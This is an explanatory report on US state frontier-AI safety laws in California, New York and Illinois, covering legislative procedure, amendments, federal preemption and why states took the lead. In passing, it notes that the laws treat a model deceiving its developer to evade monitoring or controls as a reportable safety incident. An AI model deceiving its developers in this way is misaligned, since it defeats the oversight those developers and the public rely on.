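# Why US state legislatures became the main arena for AI safety bills, and who shapes them

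## State AI safety bills and the federal power to override them

AI safety bills aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Congress has passed no general law of this kind, but three states have, California and New York in 2025 and Illinois in 2026, while the White House was trying to discourage them. The fate of these statutes depends partly on ordinary statehouse procedure and partly on preemption, the constitutional doctrine that allows federal law to override state law.

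### What counts as an AI safety bill

Very few state AI bills are safety bills. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions, including a dozen safety bills in nine states. Another 320 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people.

Most AI bills regulate a particular use of the technology and impose duties on whoever uses it that way. A safety bill regulates the developer, the company that builds the underlying model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists examples of both that New York passed in 2025. One law bans deepfakes that depict child sexual abuse. Another amends the rules on how state agencies use AI in hiring. A third requires companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a protocol for users who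 talk of harming themselves. The state's safety law, the RAISE Act, applies to a small number of developers regardless of how their customers use the models, and it concerns rare, very large harms.

The safety bills closely resemble each other. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six of them with international schemes and found the same core requirements throughout. Developers must assess the severe risks their models pose, take measures against them, and publish a document describing both, often with redactions. This document is a safety framework, though the statutes use several names for it. Many bills also require developers to report critical safety incidents, which each statute defines for itself. California's list includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it causes death or injury. It also includes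 a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Legislators have fought hardest over third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether the developer follows its own framework. Lawmakers in California and New York removed audit requirements from their bills before passage, but Illinois kept one.

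### Frontier models and 10^26 operations

A safety bill has to define which models it covers, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so legislators use training compute instead. During training, a developer adjusts a model's weights over enormous quantities of data. This takes simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one operation. California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that did 10^15 operations a second without pause would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 20,000 such chips would take around 58 days.

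Compute is a reasonable proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out. It also singles out rich companies. The lawmaker behind California's law put the cost of training such models at hundreds of millions of dollars, in a statement reproduced in a California Legislature analysis.

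A fixed compute threshold covers more models as the industry trains larger ones. Epoch AI, a research group, identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model over 10^26 operations. In May of that year it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. California and New York partly address this by reserving the heavier duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A compute threshold can also miss capable models, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique known as distillation, and get much of the performance with far less computation. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final law does not.

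### From proposal to statute

California's procedure, described in the California State Assembly's *Glossary*, is fairly typical. A legislator, called the bill's author, introduces the bill. The Rules Committee refers it to the policy committee responsible for its subject. That committee holds a hearing and may approve the bill, amend it, or in effect defeat it by holding it back. Bills that cost the state money then go to a fiscal committee. Next, the whole chamber votes, and passage takes 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly or 21 of 40 in the Senate. The other chamber repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first chamber must agree to the changes (concurrence), or the two must settle their differences in a conference committee.

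SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took less than nine months to go from introduction to law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and it passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models*. The Senate concurred a day later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and the bill became law on 29 September.

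Much of the bargaining happens through amendments, often late in the process. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists more than a dozen ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" since the committee first approved it. The amendments removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The last amendments were dated 5 September, six days before the committee's hearing, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

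The governor acts last on a California bill, which becomes law if the governor signs it or lets the deadline pass. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does. Belonging to the governor's party does not guarantee that a legislator's bill will be signed. Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers, yet Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and much stricter safety bill, in 2024.

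New York's governor has another option, the chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, explains the process in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023). The governor agrees to sign a bill if the legislature will then pass a second bill changing the first. The governor, the leaders of both chambers and the bill's author negotiate in private. The deal is not legally binding, and the original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill. However, Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that had ever failed. A governor can use one to repair drafting errors, but also to gut a bill without the press coverage a veto would bring.

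Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or to replace its entire text with California's, but she and its author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise. She signed the act in December. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

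In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that a sponsor in Sacramento is the person or group that brought the idea or wording to the legislator who authored the bill, whereas in Congress it is the member whose name is on the bill. Committee analyses name the sponsoring organisations, but the bill itself does not. SB 53 was sponsored by Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, two of which had also sponsored SB 1047.

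A sponsoring organisation may draft a bill's text, write the talking points and lobby for votes. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, found that 67 percent of bills with a listed sponsor became law in the 2013–14 session, compared with 43 percent of all bills. Selection probably explains some of that gap, since groups with lobbying budgets tend to back bills they expect to pass.

### Short sessions and small staffs

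California's legislators have an unusual amount of time and staff. *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that full-time legislatures averaged 1,250 total staff and paid members about $82,000, while part-time legislatures averaged 160 total staff and paid members about $18,000. The figures date from 2014 and 2015, but the gap is so large that their age matters little. According to the Pew Research Center, sessions average 8.5 months in California and about two months in Florida and Arkansas. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold sessions only every other year.

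A part-time legislator with little or no staff cannot work out from scratch how a developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a ready-made text from another state, an advocacy group or a company is very useful. A bill that has not passed by final adjournment lapses, and its sponsor must introduce it again, so opponents in a short session can often defeat a bill just by delaying it.

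Statehouse races are also comparatively cheap, so each dollar of outside money has more effect. Much of this money comes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts the resulting case law into express and implied preemption.

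Express preemption rests on a clause in a federal statute, and small differences in wording matter. The federal meat inspection law bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. The Supreme Court relied on that phrase to strike down California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules. The railroad safety law displaces only state rules on subjects that federal regulations are already "covering", and the Court read that word more narrowly. It threw out claims that a train had gone too fast, because federal speed limits existed, but allowed claims about inadequate warning devices at a crossing.

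Federal law can also override state law without an express preemption clause, which is called implied preemption. Field preemption applies where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states have no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot comply with both federal and state law, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Neither gives much basis for overriding state AI safety laws so far, because there is no general federal statute on the subject. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace state health and safety laws unless it makes that clear, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

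A new federal law could treat state laws in several ways, as the deadlines for incident reports illustrate. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Suppose Congress set a national deadline of 15 days.

- **Ceiling preemption** bars states from demanding more than the federal rule. New York's 72 hours would go. California's deadline could probably stay, since the Court has let states keep requirements that match federal ones under similar clauses.
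- **Floor preemption** makes the federal rule a minimum, so New York's stricter deadline would survive. Federal law on electronic payments already works like this, leaving alone state laws that protect consumers better.
- **A moratorium** bans making or enforcing state AI laws for a set period. It would suspend both deadlines, and could do so even if Congress created no federal reporting duty at all.

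If Congress wrote no preemption clause, a developer could comply with every reporting deadline by meeting New York's, which is 72 hours. To avoid New York's deadline, the developer would have to persuade a court that Congress had wanted a single national deadline.

Federal bills that preempt state law usually include savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law left in force. These clauses give less protection than they appear to. The federal vehicle safety law has one that preserves liability under common law, the law judges develop through lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court relied on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt an injured driver's claims. It then held that the claims were impliedly preempted because they conflicted with the federal scheme.

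### The dormant Commerce Clause

State laws face a second constitutional limit that applies even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business. Courts can also strike down a law that treats all businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. AI developers can argue that New York's rules in effect govern a product sold everywhere, because nobody trains one frontier model for New York and another for Ohio. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs and refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it changes how firms behave elsewhere.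 Drafters still take precautions, and the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a limit that MultiState thinks could help it in court. Congress can also lift the constitutional limit by authorising the state laws it affects.

### What a president or an agency can do without a statute

An executive order directs federal officials, but it cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. A president can order the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, where a judge decides, and can attach conditions to federal grants to the extent Congress has allowed. The executive order of December 2025 tried both, through a litigation task force and a threat to withhold some funding from BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme. The president can also enforce existing federal law, and *Justice Department creates new task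 force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a separate body set up for that purpose in November 2026.

Agencies have somewhat more power. A federal regulation can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the authority to issue it. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net-neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic, and declared that states could not enact their own. LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* concluded that state attempts were now futile. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out the ban on state rules, because the commission had disclaimed its own authority to regulate in this way and so had no authority to stop the states.

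A policy statement, in which an agency announces how it reads existing law, is weaker still because it does not bind courts. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

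### Where things stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no federal law overrode the state safety laws. California's had been in force since January, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027. The leading bill in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what a state safety law contains. The June draft set the length of this ban at three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the draft, called instead for a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Her party was about to take control of the House.

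Positions had moved closer, but disagreements remained. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a Washington panel held on 1 December. The Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who had withdrawn a safety bill in Utah earlier in the year and planned to bring it back, accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to the three-year bar, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted one standard for all 50 states and said preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A federal minimum would still require somebody to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one, which Broadband Breakfast listed as an open question.

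## Why Congress left room and which states filled it

Congress has held hearings on AI, set up a House task force and introduced hundreds of bills, but very few have become law. State legislatures faced the same public pressure and passed about 150 AI laws in 2025 alone.

### Hundreds of federal bills, few laws

Members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI grew even faster, from 18 to 131 over the same two years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

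To become law, a federal bill normally needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. AI bills have tended to stall early. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Donald Trump on 29 September, but it was voluntary.

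The federal laws that did pass are narrow. The best known is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them.

Hatz and colleagues attribute the failure of broader bills to a lack of consensus in Congress. Members disagree within parties as well as between them. Republicans have controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency since January 2025, but they disagree about how much to regulate. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Republican Senator Josh Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Representative Kat Cammack, also a Republican, played it down, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

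Congress also lacks technical expertise. In the 1990s it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had written some 750 reports for committees over 23 years. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how lobbyists and company briefings have taken its place. The lack of expertise may make federal bills slower and worse, but it is a poor explanation for the shift to the states, because most state legislatures have even less technical help.

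### Biden's order and its repeal

President Joe Biden tried to fill part of the gap without Congress. His executive order of October 2023 called for guidance on watermarking AI-generated content and for measures on privacy, civil rights and the effects of AI on workers. It also required developers to report on their most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted.

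Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, for the reporting duty, and critics called this an abuse of the act. In March 2024 a House committee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Just Security reported that even at that hearing, lawmakers and witnesses agreed that Congress had failed to regulate AI and that this had spurred the executive branch and the states to act.

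A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he issued another that aimed to remove regulatory barriers to AI. The revocation ended the federal reporting duty, but the push for state safety laws had already begun. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, while Biden's order was in force, and SB 53 about two weeks before Trump revoked it. The revocation therefore at most strengthened the case for SB 53.

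### How the fight over preemption holds up federal bills

Any broad federal AI bill now has to settle what happens to state laws. It loses the support of members of Congress who want a single national rule if it leaves those laws in force, and of members who think the federal standard is too weak to replace them if it overrides them.

In May 2025 a House subcommittee met to discuss possible federal AI legislation, one of the first major steps toward such a law. Its members also debated a pending moratorium that would stop states from writing their own AI rules (Gross, *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations*, 2025). The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, but the dispute continued. In September Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired a hearing on the "Californication" of AI regulation, where he warned against "a patchwork of conflicting state laws"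 (Bloomberg Government, *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules*, 2025).

Federal inaction is therefore partly self-reinforcing. States legislate because Congress has not, their laws increase the demand for preemption, and the fight over preemption makes a federal law harder to pass. Lori Trahan, for example, retreated from the three-year bar in her own draft. But preemption cannot be the whole explanation, because broad AI bills also failed in 2023 and 2024, before anyone had proposed the moratorium.

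### Counting the state bills

Every tally of state AI bills shows steep growth, but the totals differ because they define an AI bill differently. Hatz and colleagues cite 191 state bills in 2023, up 440 percent from the year before, of which 14 became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), counting only bills on private-sector AI, estimated 86 that year. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives that figure and NCSL's 589 for 2025. NCSL's tracker of all AI bills, cited in the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), lists many more.

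MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* uses an especially broad definition that includes self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and budget items for AI education. Its 2025 total was 1,208 bills, compared with 1,102 in the firm's earlier breakdown by subject. The 2026 figure comes from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). Around mid-2026, Transformer reported a total of 1,346 bills in 48 states for that year but did not say who had counted them.

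| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (part of the year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI bills, cited by Hatz and colleagues | 191 | – | – | – |
| Private-sector AI bills, NCSL, cited by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan | 86 | – | 589 | – |
| All AI bills, NCSL, cited by Free State Foundation | – | – | over 1,000 | over 800 by 20 March |
| AI bills, broadly defined, MultiState | under 200 | 635 | 1,208 | 1,561 by March |
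| AI bills, Transformer | – | – | – | 1,346 by mid-year |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. MultiState's count for March 2026 is higher than Transformer's count for several months later, but this does not mean that bills disappeared. MultiState's series shows a sixfold increase between 2023 and 2025. By March, the 2026 total had passed the total for all of 2025, even though four state legislatures did not meet in 2026.

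Most of these bills fail, and most that pass require little of AI companies. States enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates, and 22 applied only to government bodies. The other 28 imposed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, including the two safety laws in California and New York.

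### Which states have passed frontier laws

By the end of 2025, every state except Missouri and Rhode Island had enacted at least one AI law, according to Stanford HAI. California had passed the most since 2016, with 62, followed by Maryland with 28, Virginia with 25 and Utah with 24. These counts are probably low, because Stanford HAI includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

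Legislators from both parties have proposed frontier laws in several other states. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes a bill that Sarah Lightner, a Republican in the Michigan House, introduced in June 2025, which would have required annual third-party audits. In 2026 Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found frontier bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The Massachusetts bill copied California's text, while most of the others added provisions of their own.

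Of those six states, only Illinois passed its bill. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that Connecticut adopted one part of the California and New York approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits. Although state legislatures are the main arena for AI bills in most of the country, only three have enacted frontier laws.

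### The Brookings study of leading and lagging states

The most systematic attempt to explain which states are active on AI comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, January 2026) analyses 385 AI bills, with at least one from every state. The bills come from Brookings' tracking of the 2025 sessions, although elsewhere the article gives the period as January 2023 to October 2025. It groups about 20 subjects into three types: protecting individuals, transparency and trust in information, and setting up systems for governing AI.

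They then compared the number of bills in each state with five conditions: the age of its population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and how the state tends to vote. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that the most active states share, and separately for those that the least active states share. This method is useful when states may reach the same result for different reasons, but it does not estimate how much each condition contributes on its own.

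Two combinations of state traits were associated with a large number of AI bills overall: a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations. Nevada and Virginia had only the first, and Massachusetts and Connecticut had only the second.

Three combinations were associated with few bills: a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, and an older population with a Republican governor. South Carolina, Montana and West Virginia fit all three. The patterns were less clear for individual types of bill.

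| Type of bill | States with many bills | States with few bills |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting individuals | Democratic-leaning, with high income and high poverty (California, New York) | Republican electorate; Republican governor; or low income with high poverty |
| Transparency and trust | Democratic-leaning with a Republican governor, and either low income or high poverty (Vermont, Nevada, Virginia) | Republican electorate; low income with a Democratic governor; or high income and low poverty with a Republican governor |
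| Systems of governance | High income, with either high poverty or a Democratic governor (Colorado, Illinois, California) | Strongly Republican; or an older population with low income, high poverty or a Republican governor |

Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and institutions to legislate on AI, while others have the means but are ideologically opposed to regulation. The leading states are younger, wealthier and more Democratic because such states tend to face neither barrier.

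The broad pattern is plausible, but the details deserve less confidence. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, so some combinations will describe only one or two of the 50 states. The transparency results rest on a few states, and the paper reports that these combinations explain little. It also lists Virginia with a Republican governor in the transparency results and a Democratic one in the governance results. Virginia had a Republican governor throughout 2025.

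A larger problem is that the study counts bills introduced, whether or not they became law. The Consumer Federation of America found that states Trump won in 2024 introduced 448 of 1,065 AI bills in 2025, or 42 percent, but that more AI bills became law in red states than in blue ones. Trump won 31 states, so that is about 14 bills for each of them and more than 30 for each of the others. Democratic states do introduce far more bills on average, but Republican states still pass a good number of laws, partly because there are more Republican states.

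### Testing federal inaction against other explanations

Federal inaction cannot explain the timing of the surge, because Congress had no general AI law before 2022 either. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) counts only about 150 AI bills considered by states from 2019 to 2022. States considered more than that in 2023 alone. The obvious change was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and about 500 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. These were county, city and township officials rather than state legislators, and Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other influences, but the rise fits the jump in bills in Congress and the states.

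Congress's inaction helps explain why the new demand produced state laws. SB 1047's supporters argued openly that California should put guardrails on AI if Congress would not. States had also regulated other technologies when Congress was slow to act, which led the Carnegie Endowment (2025) to call them "regulators of first resort".

A better test would be a subject on which Congress did act, and deepfakes come closest. States passed 67 laws on them in 2025, the year Trump signed the Take It Down Act. But he signed it in May, when many legislatures had finished or nearly finished their sessions, so the 2025 figures cannot show whether states keep legislating as much after Congress acts.

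OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, which gives its legislators a reason to take an interest in AI and gives its laws unusual reach. But New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws even though none of the four is based there, while Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, has not passed one.

A local technology industry may also affect whether bills pass. In a follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that a weak business environment was the condition most strongly associated with AI bills not passing. They suggest that such states have fewer experts to testify and less outside pressure to act. But bills also tended not to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states, and they speculate that powerful technology companies there resist regulation. Their index measures general business conditions,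 such as access to capital and entrepreneurship, so it cannot isolate the effect of having an AI developer in the state.

One-party control of a state's government explains little about AI laws in general, although a party that holds the governorship and both chambers, known as a trifecta, should find it easier to pass a law. By July 2026, 61 percent of Republican trifectas and 69 percent of Democratic ones had enacted AI legislation that year, according to Brennen. Jacobson and colleagues cite earlier research in which one-party control did not explain which states adopted AI laws.

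Party control looks more important for frontier laws, since all three states that have them are Democratic trifectas. Democratic control may be close to a requirement while the White House opposes such laws, but it is clearly not enough, since most Democratic trifectas have no frontier law and California's first attempt, SB 1047, ended in a veto.

States can legislate quickly. Plural's *The AI Governance Watch April 2026* (2026) counted 19 new AI laws in two weeks as the shorter sessions drew to a close. Texas, whose legislature meets only every other year, enacted 12 in 2025, second only to California. But speed does not explain the frontier laws, because all three came from legislatures that work full-time or close to it. The number of legislatures probably matters more than their speed. With 50 legislatures, a passage rate of about 12 percent is enough to produce more than a hundred laws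 a year, whereas a federal bill can pass only in Congress.

Personal ambition may have motivated some lawmakers, though the evidence is circumstantial. Wiener and Alex Bores, the Assembly author of New York's RAISE Act, both announced campaigns for Congress in October 2025. Wiener did so about three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, and Bores while his bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. A prominent law on a national issue is useful to a state legislator who wants national office. But Wiener had been working on frontier legislation for at least 20 months by then, which conviction would explain as well as ambition does. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a different ambition, the hope among state legislators that their laws might become national standards if Congress did nothing.

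Individual initiative seems to matter. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2 percent of those they contacted, and studied laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that the people promoting early AI bills won support from both parties by attaching AI to whichever existing policy field was politically easiest, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

**Consumer protection** is the strongest rival explanation for AI bills in general. States have long policed deceptive and dangerous products, so they did not need a new role to regulate chatbots or insurers' use of AI. This explains both the subjects states choose and the interest from both parties. By Brennen's count, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026.

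It explains frontier laws less well. Preventing catastrophes is very different from ordinary consumer protection, though frontier laws use some of the same tools, such as mandatory disclosure and enforcement by the state attorney general. In 2026, legislators in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah tried to bring the two closer by adding child-safety requirements to their frontier bills, including a requirement to publish plans for protecting children. None of the three bills became law.

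## How California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier laws

All three frontier laws go back to California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and required developers to hire outside auditors. None of the three laws contains the ban, and only the Illinois law requires the audit. The laws mostly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

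### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable such harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable.

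The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, adjust by regulation which models the law covered, and set standards for auditors. The attorney general could have demanded unredacted safety records and asked a court for damages or an injunction. Employees could have reported violations to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

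The bill based fines on the cost of the computing used to train a model. If the model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could owe up to 10 percent of that cost, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million to train, about the smallest the bill covered, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

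In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he thought a California-only approach might be warranted while Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and he commissioned an expert report to provide that evidence.

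The three laws that followed the veto dropped the strict standards but still apply only to models above the same compute threshold, which is not quite what this reasoning implied. They also reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which narrows their coverage further.

### SB 53 grew in July and shrank in September

In April 2025, Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, still contained only protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Senate Judiciary Committee staff had received no timely opposition to it. The full Senate passed the bill in May by 37 votes to 0.

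Newsom's experts published their report in June. By the time the Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 53 on 16 July, it had become a full frontier bill. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, a report on each model they released, and their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill stricter. According to its analysis for the hearing, the amendments required annual third-party audits, but not until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Developers would have to warn the authorities of an imminent threat within 24 hours. The committee also softened the bill by exempting developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

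Amendments dated 5 September took much of this back. The table compares the two versions.

| Provision | SB 53 around the July hearing | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Revenue test | $100 million for all duties | $500 million for the heavier duties, none for the basic ones |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
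| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public, with redactions | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
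| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Size of catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |

The narrower list of incidents probably matters most. The July text gave a developer whose weights were stolen 15 days to tell the state. The law requires a report only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, by which time the report is much less useful as a warning. The committee's staff described incident reporting as a way to catch harms before they grow into catastrophes, but three of the four kinds of incident on the law's list require someone to have been harmed already.

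The amendments ended whistleblower protection for contractors, including some who are likely to notice a problem. The committee's staff pointed out that auditors lost protection, as did red-teamers, the outside specialists developers often pay to attack a model and find its weaknesses.

The requirements for reports on new models also became less detailed. The July version of the bill would have required developers to disclose how much access they gave outside testers and what limits they placed on what those testers could say. A developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk would also have had to explain why. The enacted version requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps the developer took under its framework.

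A few changes instead made the requirements stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 casualties to 50. Developers with little revenue, which the July amendments had exempted altogether, must now report incidents, publish a short factual report on each frontier model and follow the whistleblower rules.

The staff attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns" without tying any of them to a particular group, so it is hard to tell who obtained what. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still wanted a 60-day period to correct violations before any fine and an exemption for models that somebody else had substantially modified. They also called the quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary. They got none of these changes. The amendments had just raised the bill's company-size threshold fivefold, and the three groups quoted the governor's own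 experts, who had warned against such thresholds because a small firm can build a dangerous model.

The bill had lost its unanimous support by September, when eight senators voted against the final text. Newsom signed the text as the legislature had passed it, so his influence on the law came largely through his earlier veto and the report he commissioned.

### New York replaced its own law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final shape. It was much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes its main prohibition. Large developers could not release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage.

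The rest of the bill followed the same pattern. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, as MultiState explains, and certain models distilled from them. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047's percentages would have produced for a model with $100 million in computing costs.

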